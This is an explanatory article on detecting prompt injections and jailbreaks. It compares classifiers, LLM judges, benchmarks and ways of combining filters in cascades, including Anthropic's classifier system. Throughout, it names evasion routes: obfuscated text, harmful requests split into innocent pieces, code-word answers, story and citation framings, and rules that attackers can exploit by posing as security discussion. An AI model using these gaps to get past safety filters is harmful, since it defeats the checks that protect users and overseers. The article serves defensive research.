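*Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) measures how far an injected prompt has moved in embedding space from a clean version of the same prompt, instead of comparing it with old attacks. However, the tests used matched pairs of clean and injected prompts, and a deployed filter rarely has the clean version.

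### Training an encoder classifier

An encoder is a language model that converts a text into numbers instead of continuing it. To make a classifier, a builder adds a final layer that turns those numbers into two scores, one for "attack" and one for "harmless". The probability of an attack is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{attack}}-z_{\text{harmless}})}}$$

With scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. During fine-tuning, the builder runs labelled examples through the model and adjusts its weights to make the correct label more probable.

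Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a classifier of this kind, with versions of 22 million and 86 million parameters, both tiny for language models. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) describes the training of a similar classifier in more detail. Li and Liu combined 20 public datasets and some generated examples into a set of 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, and trained the model on it for three passes. The model reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so a builder has to split longer documents or risk missing an injection near the end.

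Such a classifier has no explicit definition of an attack, so it can use any feature that separates the two groups in training, including one that has little to do with meaning.

### Using a language model as judge

Meta's Llama Guard models are language models fine-tuned to judge safety. The system gives the model a policy listing forbidden kinds of content, followed by the text to judge, and the model answers "safe" or "unsafe". It can also name the category of harm. If the system has access to the model's token probabilities, it can compute a score:

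score = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe))

If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.72 and "safe" 0.18, the score is 0.8. A general-purpose model such as GPT-4o can do the same job from written instructions, without additional training.

A judge can draw on much more knowledge than a small encoder, but its training may still reward shortcuts. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) revealed prompts to several guard models one word at a time. In their examples, the phrase "credit card details" largely determined the verdict, and moving it within the prompt could reverse the decision. They attribute this to training that focuses on predicting a single verdict word.

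### Cost and thresholds

The times in the table come from Li and Liu's tests, which did not include an embedding comparison.

| | Embedding comparison | Encoder classifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data the builder needs | Known attacks | Thousands of labelled attacks and harmless texts | A written policy, plus labelled texts if the builder trains the judge |
| Response to a new attack | Add it to the database | Retrain | Change the policy or retrain |
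| Time per prompt | One encoder run and a database search | About 15 milliseconds | 0.8 seconds for Llama Guard 3, 7.9 seconds for GPT-4o |
| Basis of the threshold | Similarity | Probability of an attack | Probability of "unsafe", if available |

The time for GPT-4o presumably includes network delays, so counting operations gives a fairer idea of running costs. Llama Guard 3 needed about 23 times as many operations as a typical encoder classifier. For a service that checks every prompt, this is likely to matter more than the one-off cost of training. Training an encoder classifier takes only one graphics processor, though collecting and checking the labels can be expensive.

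The simplest way to set any of these thresholds is to choose a maximum false positive rate and score a sample of harmless prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a limit of 1 percent, the threshold goes between the tenth and eleventh highest scores. The builder then measures recall at that threshold on a separate set of attacks.

The sample should resemble the service's own traffic, because a score of 0.9 rarely means a 90 percent chance of harm. Lek and colleagues measured the average gap between guard models' confidence and their accuracy. For Llama Guard 3, the gap was 2 percentage points on one test set and 27 on another. A threshold chosen on public data may therefore produce a very different false-positive rate on the service's traffic.

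### Harmless prompts that contain attack vocabulary

Words such as "ignore" are common in both attacks and ordinary requests. ProtectAI's widely used injection classifier labelled a question about ignoring a warning in some code as an injection. Li and Liu call this error over-defence and built a test set called NotInject to measure it.

They first looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in attacks than in harmless texts. GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers removed the irrelevant ones, leaving a list of trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, split equally between those with one, two and three trigger words.

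ProtectAI's classifier flagged 43 percent of NotInject, compared with 14 percent of ordinary harmless prompts. The first version of Prompt Guard flagged 99 percent of NotInject, but it also flagged 73 percent of the ordinary harmless prompts, so trigger words explain only part of its errors.

Newer guard models produce far fewer false positives on this test. Lek and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4 flagged only 3 of the 339 sentences and Qwen3Guard flagged 5. IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 20, and its false-positive rate rose from 1.8 percent with one trigger word to 10.6 percent with three. However, these models are mainly harmful-content detectors, and a filter that rarely detects injections will also rarely flag sentences that resemble them. In Li and Liu's tests, Llama Guard 3 flagged one NotInject sentence but detected only 28 percent of attacks.

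To reduce false positives, Li and Liu first run the trained classifier on each token in its vocabulary separately. No single token is an attack, so any token the classifier flags reveals a bias. They then have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, add these to the training data, and retrain the classifier. False positives on NotInject fell from 36 to 13 percent, and recall rose from 76 to 77 percent.

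This is a good result, but the test favours the remedy because the extra training sentences came from the same model and the same kind of prompt as NotInject. The classifier may have learned to recognise that style of sentence as harmless.

### PIDS-Bench

*PIDS-Bench*, published in September 2026, tests this possibility with harmless prompts from other sources. Its main dataset has 35,000 prompts, divided into 27,093 for training, 3,989 for choosing thresholds and 3,918 for testing. All paraphrases of a prompt go into the same part, so a classifier can't score well by memorizing near-copies of test prompts.

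Five more sets test particular weaknesses. One contains 1,472 difficult harmless prompts. The researchers wrote 600 of these to resemble attacks and took the other 872 from public collections of conversations and instructions, choosing ones about topics such as security and system prompts. The other four sets contain obfuscated attacks, prompts from specialised fields, prompts in altered formats, and a balanced selection of attack types.

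The researchers trained three detectors on the benchmark's training data: a TF-IDF word counter and two encoders, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They also tested a set of handwritten rules and four existing detectors, which they did not train further. In the table, the F1 score is for the ordinary test set, and the other columns are false-positive rates in percent. The threshold is 0.5 for every detector that gives a probability.

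| Detector | F1 | All difficult harmless prompts | Those from public sources | Altered formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF word counter | 0.97 | 40.9 | 46.2 | 79.2 |
| DistilBERT | 0.98 | 47.0 | 46.1 | 78.3 |
| DeBERTa | 0.99 | 38.3 | 31.4 | 81.1 |
| ProtectAI | 0.90 | 21.6 | 8.3 | 45.3 |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.80 | 80.4 | 82.5 | 100.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.54 | 15.2 | 10.2 | 33.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.57 | 18.0 | 23.7 | 22.2 |
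| Handwritten rules | 0.07 | 22.9 | – | – |

The F1 scores don't allow a fair ranking of all the detectors, since only the first three trained on data like the test set. A high F1 score also reveals little about false positives. DeBERTa flagged 1.2 percent of ordinary harmless prompts but 31.4 percent of the public harmless prompts about security and similar topics. The second rate doesn't predict the rate for general traffic, but it is a concern for anyone building an assistant for programmers or security staff.

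Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. DeBERTa gave about a third of the difficult harmless prompts scores above 0.9, as high as those of real attacks. No threshold on any of the three trained detectors brought false positives on the public prompts down to 10 percent while keeping F1 at 0.95 or more. The best average for DeBERTa was 22.6 percent.

Retraining with 419 harmless prompts in the style of the handwritten ones helped only with prompts of that style. DeBERTa's false-positive rate fell from 48.1 to 0.1 percent on the handwritten set, but only from 31.4 to 31.0 percent on the public set. This suggests that Li and Liu's remedy may also work less well on real requests than on NotInject. The obvious next step, which the researchers did not try, would be to retrain on harmless prompts from public conversations.

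ProtectAI's result is more encouraging than the researchers' discussion implies. Its false positive rate on the public prompts is 8.3 percent, which meets their target, and its recall on the test set is 86 percent. Its F1 score of 0.90 falls short of their other target, but many services might prefer this balance between false positives and recall.

The handwritten rules caught only 3.5 percent of attacks in the test set, with no false positives there, but they flagged 22.9 percent of the difficult harmless prompts. The researchers conclude that much of the over-defence comes from the vocabulary of security itself, since even a fixed list of patterns produces it. This is plausible, and the word counter and the encoders make similar errors, which supports it. But the rules don't represent structural filters in general well, since prompt-shield's patterns did much better on other benchmarks.

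A prompt's form also affects how the encoders classify it. DeBERTa flagged 59 percent of the public harmless prompts that used phrasing such as "act as a" or "imagine you are", compared with 25 percent of the rest.

Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. The researchers calculate that if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, only 7 percent of the prompts DeBERTa flags would be real attacks. This calculation uses the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts, so traffic about security would lower that share.

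### Obfuscated attacks

A semantic filter can judge a hidden request only if it can recover the request's meaning, and a small encoder may be less able to do that than the large model it protects.

*PIDS-Bench* contains 405 attacks with digits in place of letters, look-alike letters or zero-width characters. DistilBERT and DeBERTa both caught about 99 percent of them. However, the training data contained the same kinds of obfuscation, and the word counter, which cannot work out altered spellings, caught 97 percent. It must have relied on intact words or on altered spellings it had learned in training. The results are therefore weak evidence that an encoder can recover hidden meaning.

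Prompt Guard 2 caught 32 percent of the obfuscated attacks and Llama Guard 3 caught 48 percent. Their recall was similarly low on the ordinary test set, at 37 and 42 percent respectively, so obfuscation was probably not the main reason they missed attacks. None of these results covers a cipher that an attacker invents.

### Unfamiliar data

Classifiers usually do best on text from the same source as their training data. *Beyond Pattern Matching* notes that classifiers with false-positive rates below 1 percent on their own test sets get those rates because the training and test data match. A builder who installs one will use it on different text.

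In *PIDS-Bench*, DistilBERT's errors depended on the subject, which overall accuracy figures would hide. Its recall fell to 44 percent when attacks used programming vocabulary, but stayed above 99 percent for medicine, law and finance. With legal text, the problem was false positives. DistilBERT flagged 25 percent of harmless legal passages on average, though the rate varied widely between training runs.

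Changing the format had a larger effect. DeBERTa's false positive rate reached 72 percent when the researchers put prompts inside JSON, a common data format, 80 percent when they padded them with other text, and 92 percent when they added an opening that resembled a system prompt. These figures are a worst case, because the harmless prompts came from the difficult set, where the rate was already 38 percent. Still, the changes were meant to preserve the meaning, and a filter that depended only on meaning would not have reacted to them. Agents read a lot of JSON, so this is a serious problem for anyone filtering tool outputs.

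### Judging a sentence in context

Some sentences are harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, gives the example "Delete all previous output". In a disk utility's manual, the sentence tells a human reader how to use the program. In a news article that an assistant retrieves, it may be an attempt to control the assistant. The words have the same meaning in both, but the intended reader and the relevance to the user's request differ.

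Rai's October 2026 study proposes a filter for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and adds them to the prompt. The filter reads the user's question and the retrieved text together, writes a short explanation, and then labels the text safe, suspicious or malicious.

To train the semantic filter, Rai used a language model with 35 billion parameters to generate 5,233 labelled pairs of questions and documents. A second model, with 120 billion parameters, labelled the pairs again without access to the first labels. The two sets of labels matched for 95 percent of the pairs. Rai then fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on 3,835 of the matching examples, which took less than 15 minutes on one desktop machine.

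The test set for recall and false positives has 659 agreed examples. A separate test has 120 pairs of documents. Each pair shares an identical sentence that is harmless in one document and an injection in the other. A filter passes a pair only if it labels both documents correctly. The table gives all results in percent.

| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate | Pairs fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
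| Regular expressions | 68.8 | 12.9 | 17.5 |
| ProtectAI | 88.8 | 7.0 | 54.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 43.7 | 45.9 | 26.7 |
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 90.0 | 69.0 | 9.2 |
| Rai's model before fine-tuning | 11.6 | 5.9 | 11.7 |
| Rai's model after fine-tuning | 99.4 | 2.6 | 75.0 |

The fine-tuned model did much better than regular expressions on every measure. Llama Guard had lower recall and more false positives than the regular expressions, so a semantic filter is not always better than a structural one. Prompt Guard's high recall is of little use because it also flagged most harmless documents.

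It is less clear how much the user's question contributed. The other filters don't use the question, but they read the whole retrieved document, and the two documents in a pair differ outside the shared sentence. ProtectAI got over half the pairs right without the question, although Rai argues that filters can't do well on the pairs if they ignore it. When Rai removed the question from the main test, the fine-tuned model's recall fell only from 99.4 to 98.7 percent, and false positives rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent. Rai did not report the same experiment on the pairs, where the question should matter most.

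The labels on the pairs are also doubtful. Rai calls them reliable by construction and used them all, even though the larger model's output contradicted at least one label in roughly half the pairs. The fine-tuned model had also trained on examples from the same generator as the test, an advantage the other public filters lacked. The study is good evidence that a small model can learn to judge instructions by their surroundings, but weaker evidence that reading the question accounts for the result.

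More context can also mislead a filter. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one. They asked guard models to judge only the response, so the verdict should not have changed. After the unsafe prompts, the rate of responses labelled unsafe rose by 21 percentage points for Llama Guard 3 and 42 points for Qwen3Guard.

Rai's filter takes about 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for a single request, mostly because it writes an explanation before the label. It also fails on attacks that contain no instructions. The fine-tuned model flagged 0.7 percent of 300 retrieved passages that stated false facts to produce wrong answers, down from 14.3 percent before fine-tuning. Rai considers such passages outside the filter's purpose and recommends a separate check on facts.

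## Choosing how to join the two filters

A builder who combines a structural and a semantic filter needs a rule for prompts on which the filters disagree. Blocking a prompt when either filter flags it catches more attacks but also rejects more harmless prompts. Blocking only when both flag it does fewer of both. The builder can also add the two scores, run the cheaper filter first to save money, or train one model to do both jobs.

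Suppose the structural filter has 60 percent recall and a 2 percent false-positive rate (FPR), and the semantic filter has 85 percent recall and a 3 percent FPR.

### The OR rule

The OR rule blocks a prompt if either filter flags it. Out of 1,000 attacks, the structural filter flags 600 and the semantic filter flags 850. The OR rule therefore blocks between 850 and 1,000 attacks, depending on how many both filters flag. If the semantic filter flags all 600 attacks that the structural filter flags, the rule blocks 850. If the structural filter flags all 150 attacks that the semantic filter misses, both filters flag only 450 of the same attacks, and the rule blocks all 1,000.

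In general, let the two filters have recalls *r*₁ and *r*₂, and let *b* be the share of attacks that both flag. Then

$$R_{OR} = r_1 + r_2 - b, \qquad R_{AND} = b, \qquad \max(0,\, r_1+r_2-1) \;\leq\; b \;\leq\; \min(r_1, r_2)$$

The same formulas give the combined false-positive rate (FPR) when the *r*s are the two filters' individual FPRs and *b* is the share of harmless prompts that both filters flag. With individual FPRs of 2 and 3 percent, *b* is between 0 and 2 percent, so the OR rule's FPR is between 3 and 5 percent.

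If the filters' errors are independent, both miss 0.40 × 0.15 = 6 percent of attacks. The OR rule then has a recall of 94 percent and an FPR of 4.94 percent. If the filters tend to miss the same attacks, recall will be lower.

The OR rule blocks everything that either filter would block alone, so its recall and false positive rate are at least as high as those of each filter. If false positives fall after a filter is added under an OR rule, something else must have changed, such as a threshold or the test data.

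The upper bound also helps in setting thresholds. A service that can tolerate an FPR of 3 percent could tune the structural filter to an FPR of 1 percent and the semantic filter to 2 percent, and the combined FPR could not exceed 3 percent. Each filter would then catch fewer attacks, which reduces the benefit of having two.

*Palisade* (2024) describes a prompt-injection detector that joins its layers with an OR rule. One layer is a language model that must give its verdict in a fixed format. Some attacks make this model follow their instructions instead, and the system then counts the prompt as an injection by default. DoubtProbe has two branches, and Yin and colleagues found a higher false positive rate for the full system than for either branch alone, as expected under an OR rule.

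### The AND rule

The AND rule blocks a prompt only if both filters flag it. In the example, its recall is between 45 and 60 percent and its FPR is between 0 and 2 percent. The rule reduces false positives but misses more attacks, because an attacker needs to get past only one filter.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on AI tools for testing computer security, analyses a judge that checks only what an earlier detector has flagged. If the judge's errors are independent of the detector's, their recalls multiply, and so do their FPRs. The example's AND rule would then have a recall of 0.60 × 0.85 = 51 percent and an FPR of 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06 percent.

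The paper also calculates the likelihood ratio (recall divided by FPR), which measures how strongly a flag suggests an attack. The ratio is 30 for the structural filter, 28 for the semantic filter, 850 for the AND rule and 19 for the OR rule. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, about 46 percent of the prompts blocked by the AND rule are attacks, compared with 3 percent for the semantic filter alone and 2 percent for the OR rule.

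The 46 percent figure is probably too optimistic, because the *PIDS-Bench* results suggest that harmless questions about security can set off both filters. Such prompts push the AND rule's FPR towards its upper bound of 2 percent, where at most 3 percent of blocked prompts would be attacks.

An AND rule makes the most sense when a false alarm has serious consequences, such as a suspended user account. For an ordinary refusal, the rule's recall of about 50 percent is hard to justify if the semantic filter alone can reach 85 percent.

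### Weighted scores

OR and AND rules use only the filters' verdicts, which discards information about how suspicious each prompt looked. A weighted score keeps it:

$$s = w \cdot s_{structural} + (1-w) \cdot s_{semantic}, \qquad \text{block if } s > t$$

Suppose each filter alone would block at 0.8, and a combined filter averages their scores and blocks at 0.6. An attack that scores 0.6 on structure and 0.7 on meaning would pass an OR rule, but the combined filter would block it because its average is 0.65. A harmless question about encodings might score 0.85 on structure and 0.1 on meaning. The OR rule would block it, but the combined filter would let it through because its average is 0.475.

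A weighted score can therefore reduce both kinds of error, or increase both if the weights are poor. The four rates in the example are not enough to predict which will happen, so the builder has to score a labelled sample of prompts with both filters and choose the weights and threshold from the results.

The scores also need comparable scales. Perplexity can run into the thousands while a probability stays below 1, so the probability would have almost no effect on a simple average. Even with comparable scales, a low score from one filter can cancel out a high score from the other. A separate rule that blocks any prompt with an extreme score on either filter would prevent this but add some false positives.

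The structural score can itself be a weighted sum. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes one that adds 3.6 for an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions and 0.9 for words from harmful subjects. It subtracts 1.0 if the prompt discusses topics such as system prompts or jailbreak detection without other signs of an attack. The subtraction should reduce false positives on questions about security, but it gives attackers a reason to phrase their prompts as discussions of security.

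### Cascades and their cost

The builder can run the two filters at the same time or one after the other. Running them in parallel is faster when both have to check every prompt, since the user waits only for the slower one. Running them in series can be much cheaper, because the costly filter can skip some prompts. The expected cost per prompt is

$$C = c_1 + e \cdot c_2$$

where *c*₁ is the cost of the filter that runs first, *c*₂ is the cost of the other, and *e* is the share of prompts that go on to it.

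Suppose the structural filter uses 1 unit of compute per prompt, the semantic filter uses 100, and nearly all traffic is harmless. If the structural filter blocks the 2 percent of prompts it flags and passes the rest to the semantic filter, the verdicts are the same as under an OR rule. This saves almost no compute, because 98 percent of prompts still reach the semantic filter and the average is 1 + 0.98 × 100 = 99 units per prompt.

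The large saving comes from allowing prompts early. If the structural filter allows everything it doesn't flag, only 2 percent of prompts reach the semantic filter, and the cost falls to 3 units. However, the system then blocks only prompts that both filters flag, which is an AND rule. The semantic filter never checks the 40 percent of attacks that the structural filter missed, although it would have caught most or all of them (25 to 40 percent of all attacks, depending on how the filters' errors overlap).

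The system can catch some of these attacks if the structural filter uses a lower threshold for sending prompts to the semantic filter. Suppose that at this threshold the structural filter flags 90 percent of attacks and 20 percent of harmless prompts. The builder could send all the flagged prompts to the semantic filter, or add a second, higher threshold above which the structural filter blocks prompts itself. The semantic filter would then check only the prompts between the two thresholds. The table assumes that the filters' errors are independent.

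| Arrangement | Cost per prompt | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic filter alone | 100 | 85% | 3% |
| Structural filter blocks early | 99 | 94% | 4.9% |
| Structural filter allows early | 3 | 51% | 0.06% |
| Same, with a lower threshold | 21 | 76.5% | 0.6% |
| Two thresholds | 19 | 85.5% | 2.5% |

With two thresholds, the cascade is about as accurate as the semantic filter alone and costs a fifth as much to run. But its recall cannot exceed 90 percent, however good the semantic filter is, because the structural filter allows the other 10 percent of attacks without passing them on. Those are likely to be harmful requests in ordinary prose, which the semantic filter is meant to catch.

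In a robot test reported in *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) placed a rule-based filter in front of an LLM judge and ran 570 trials with disguised injections. The injections succeeded in 58 trials. In all 58, the rules had passed the text as clean, so the judge never saw it and a better judge would not have helped.

One way to measure the loss is to run the semantic filter on a random sample of the prompts that the structural filter allowed early. Checking 1 percent of them would add about 1 unit to the average cost in the example. If the semantic filter flags many real attacks in the sample, the threshold for sending prompts to it is too high.

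The semantic filter can also go first. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, a semantic score decides the clear cases, and only the uncertain ones go to a fallback or are rescored. If the semantic filter is the one that needs more compute, this order loses much of the reduction in compute, but it prevents a structural filter with weak patterns from passing a fluent attack. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) points out that cascades fix their routing rule before seeing the input, and proposes choosing detectors separately for each input.

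If the structural filter decodes hidden text before the semantic filter reads it, the bounds above must be calculated using the semantic filter's recall on the decoded text, not the original.

### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic has tested cascades on real traffic. Its original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Attackers could get past it by splitting a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless, or by having the model answer in code words that seemed innocent when read without the question.

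Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced these with a single classifier that reads the output together with the input. This made the system harder to fool but increased compute by 50 percent. They then built a cascade, in which a smaller classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10 percent of it to the larger one. The smaller classifier uses about a third as much compute as the larger one.

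If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute, the cascade uses 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The smaller classifier accounts for 77 percent of that, so the best way to save more was to reduce the compute used by the first stage. For the final system, Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already produces internally while writing. The probe uses almost no extra compute and passes on 5.5 percent of traffic, so the total is about 0.055 units. This is about one-eighth of the cascade's compute, which matches the eightfold reduction they report.

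When the probe passes an exchange on to the classifier, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The system is therefore a cascade followed by a weighted score. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's errors and the classifier's were more independent of each other than the errors of two classifiers were, which helps explain why combining them worked well.

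The table compares the four systems and gives each one's compute use relative to the original design. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
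| One classifier for both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-classifier cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cascade accounts for only part of the compute savings. Updating the classifier alone cut compute about threefold between the second and third rows, so adding a smaller classifier in front reduced it by roughly another factor of two. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1 percent to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

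The evidence on safety is less clear because the counts are small. At the two-classifier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal one or two high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding one doesn't show that the final system is safer. Still, the cascades use far less compute than the single classifier, with no sign of a large loss in safety.

Anthropic also reports that refusals fell 87 percent from the original system, from the 0.38 percent published in 2025 to 0.05 percent. Measured against the 0.073 percent in the table, the drop is about a third. The two-classifier cascade refused less than the final system.

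Here too, attacks could get through if the first stage allows them. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this risk by setting the smaller classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks from internal tests. The extra false positives were acceptable because a flag at this stage only triggers another check. However, all the classifiers and the probe look for harmful content, and none is a structural filter. The results are good evidence for cascades but don't show how much a structural filter adds to a semantic one.

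### Allowing, referring or blocking

A filter with three possible outcomes can treat disagreement differently from agreement. For example, it could block a prompt that both filters flag, refer one that only one filter flags, and allow the rest. With independent errors, the filters in the example would give these results:

| | Block | Refer | Allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 51% | 43% | 6% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.06% | 4.88% | 95.06% |

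If the reviewer handling referrals is always right, the system has the OR rule's recall of 94 percent and the AND rule's FPR of 0.06 percent. If the reviewer is wrong a tenth of the time, recall falls to about 90 percent and the FPR rises to about 0.5 percent. Referral therefore reduces both kinds of error compared with the semantic filter alone, but it needs an accurate reviewer and makes some users wait.

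Too many referrals can make human review impossible. A service with a million harmless prompts a day would have to review 48,800. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) found in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* that a layered filter called CASCADE referred 68.5 percent of all traffic to a human in one test.

An option that uses less compute is to send the prompt to the protected model with a warning attached. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang et al., 2026) tests two filters that do this. One, the static filter, is a guard model that reads each prompt once. It blocks prompts it labels unsafe and attaches a report of about 28 tokens to the rest.

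The other filter is an agent that can search for known attack patterns, extract names and relationships, and run other classifiers before deciding to allow, flag or block. It attaches a longer report to anything it doesn't block. The report averages about 186 or 303 tokens, depending on the model running the agent. The agent is a combined filter because it can use both patterns and meaning.

The table gives attack success rates in percent for Qwen3-Thinking on harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set.

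| Attack | No filter | Static filter | Agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 | Agent using GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic-style citations | 82 | 20 | 7 | 25 |
| Disguised request that the model reconstructs | 98 | 67 | 1 | 15 |
| Story in one message | 75 | 46 | 7 | 26 |
| Story over several messages | 100 | 69 | 54 | 50 |
| Attack on the model's reasoning | 88 | 70 | 54 | 27 |

The agent did much better than the static filter on most attacks, especially disguised requests. But the attack success rate counts any answer without a recognised refusal or safety phrase as a success, even if the answer is harmless. For the citation attack with no filter, a separate judge gave answers an average toxicity of 1.00, the lowest possible score, so most of the 82 percent counted as successes were not harmful.

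The results for disguised requests are more convincing because average toxicity also fell, from 3.18 to 2.33 with the static filter and to about 1 with either agent. The study reports no results for harmless prompts, so it is unclear how many of these the filters would block or how often a warning would make the model refuse a legitimate question.

Xu and colleagues tested the static filter and the agent as alternatives, not as a cascade. In one of their cases, a request for help with identity theft was presented as being for an educational project. The static filter labelled it safe, while the agent flagged it with one model and blocked it with the other. If a builder put the static filter first and let it allow prompts on its own, this request would not have reached the agent.

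### Joint models

The arrangements so far keep the filters separate. A joint model learns from form and meaning together, so it can detect combinations that separate filters might miss. For example, a Base64 string may be harmless alone but is suspicious alongside an instruction to decode it and obey the result.

*GuardNet* (Forough, Maheri and Haddadi, 2025) represents each prompt as a graph of its tokens. It connects neighbouring tokens to record word order, and uses a grammar parser to connect words that depend on each other. An encoder model also links each token to the others it attends to most, and gives each token an embedding that reflects its context.

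A neural network then updates each token's embedding using those of the tokens connected to it. After two rounds, it averages the embeddings and computes the probability that the prompt is an attack. If the probability is above a threshold, another network scores each token. GuardNet replaces the suspicious tokens with a placeholder and sends the altered prompt to the protected model.

Forough and colleagues tested GuardNet on two attacks. PLeak is designed to make a model reveal its hidden instructions, and LLM-Fuzzer generates jailbreaks by altering known templates. The two PLeak datasets use text from financial news and film reviews. The table gives F1 scores in percent. The baseline is TextDefense for whole prompts and Dynamic Attention for individual tokens.

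| Dataset | GuardNet, prompts | TextDefense | GuardNet, tokens | Dynamic Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLeak, financial news | 94.8 | 72.1 | 90.0 | 75.2 |
| PLeak, film reviews | 98.9 | 79.1 | 91.2 | 73.8 |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 99.8 | 66.4 | 74.7 | 48.0 |

GuardNet also did well when Forough and colleagues trained it on one PLeak dataset and tested it on the other, with F1 scores of 95.5 and 99.0 percent. This transfer is fairly easy because the attack type and the protected model's task stayed the same.

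The baselines are weak. On LLM-Fuzzer, TextDefense had 98.3 percent recall but 50.2 percent accuracy, so it flagged almost everything. A filter that flagged every prompt would get an F1 score of 66.7 percent on a test set split equally between attacks and harmless prompts, as this one appears to be. A guard model or a fine-tuned encoder would have been a more useful comparison.

High F1 scores also hide some false positives. On financial news, GuardNet caught every attack, but its precision of 90.3 percent implies a false positive rate of about 11 percent if the set was balanced. On LLM-Fuzzer, more than a third of the tokens it marked as suspicious were harmless, so replacing the marked tokens could damage a legitimate part of the request.

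GuardNet took about 40 to 50 milliseconds to check a PLeak prompt and nearly 800 for a longer LLM-Fuzzer prompt. Flagged prompts took roughly twice as long because of the check on individual tokens. For long prompts, a joint model may therefore take longer than a cascade that lets most traffic through after a quick check.

Forough and colleagues did not test GuardNet with any type of connection removed, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. The encoder's embeddings contain a lot of information about meaning and word order, and they might account for most of the result without the graph. A joint model has no separate verdicts to compare, so finding out what form contributes requires retraining the model without it.

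Keeping structural and semantic filters separate can work better than merging them into one component. When Yin and colleagues moved DoubtProbe's semantic rules into its structural branch, the merged branch performed better than either original branch alone but worse than the two used together as separate branches. Separate filters are also easier to maintain, since a developer can add a pattern or change one threshold without retraining the rest.

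## Predicting how much a second layer adds

Under the OR rule, the example filters together catch between 85 and 100 percent of attacks. Their individual miss rates can't narrow that range, because the gain from adding a second filter depends on how many of the first filter's misses it catches. Structural and semantic filters are usually paired because they are expected to miss different attacks, which is true of some attacks, but a prompt in ordinary prose can get past both.

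### Calculating the gain

A conditional miss rate is one filter's miss rate on only those attacks that another filter has missed. Suppose the semantic filter is already in place and misses 150 of 1,000 attacks. If the structural filter would miss 60 of those 150, its conditional miss rate is 40 percent, and adding it catches the other 90. In general,

gain in recall = miss rate of the existing filter × (1 − conditional miss rate of the new filter)

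In this case the structural filter's conditional and overall miss rates are both 40 percent, so the two filters' misses are independent. A miss by the semantic filter doesn't change the probability that the structural filter will miss the same attack.

Researchers often measure overlap with the phi coefficient (φ), which is the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes. It is 0 if the misses are independent and positive if the filters tend to miss the same attacks. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the two miss rates and *j* the share of attacks that both filters miss. Then

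$$\varphi = \frac{j - m_1 m_2}{\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}}, \qquad j = m_1 m_2 + \varphi\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

With miss rates of 40 and 15 percent and a phi of 0.3,

*j* = 0.40 × 0.15 + 0.3 × √(0.40 × 0.60 × 0.15 × 0.85) = 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.175 ≈ 0.112

so about 11 percent of attacks get past both filters. The table gives the results for 1,000 attacks.

| Overlap | Phi | Both filters miss | Structural filter's conditional miss rate | Extra attacks caught |
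|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.34 | 0 | 0% | 150 |
| Independent | 0 | 60 | 40% | 90 |
| Partial | 0.3 | 112 | 75% | 38 |
| Complete | 0.51 | 150 | 100% | 0 |

A phi of 0.3 sounds low, but it removes more than half of the gain that independence would give. Phi can't reach 1 in this example because the filters miss different numbers of attacks. If *m*₁ is the smaller miss rate, the largest possible value is

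$$\varphi_{max} = \sqrt{\frac{m_1(1-m_2)}{m_2(1-m_1)}}$$

which is 0.51 here. When one filter misses far more attacks than the other, the maximum can be close to 0, and a tiny phi can then mean complete overlap. The conditional miss rate is easier to interpret, but it depends on which filter is already in place. With a phi of 0.3, the structural filter misses 75 percent of what the semantic filter misses, while the semantic filter misses only 28 percent of what the structural filter misses.

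For harmless prompts, overlap helps, because two filters that reject the same ones reject fewer in total.

### The case for pairing form with meaning

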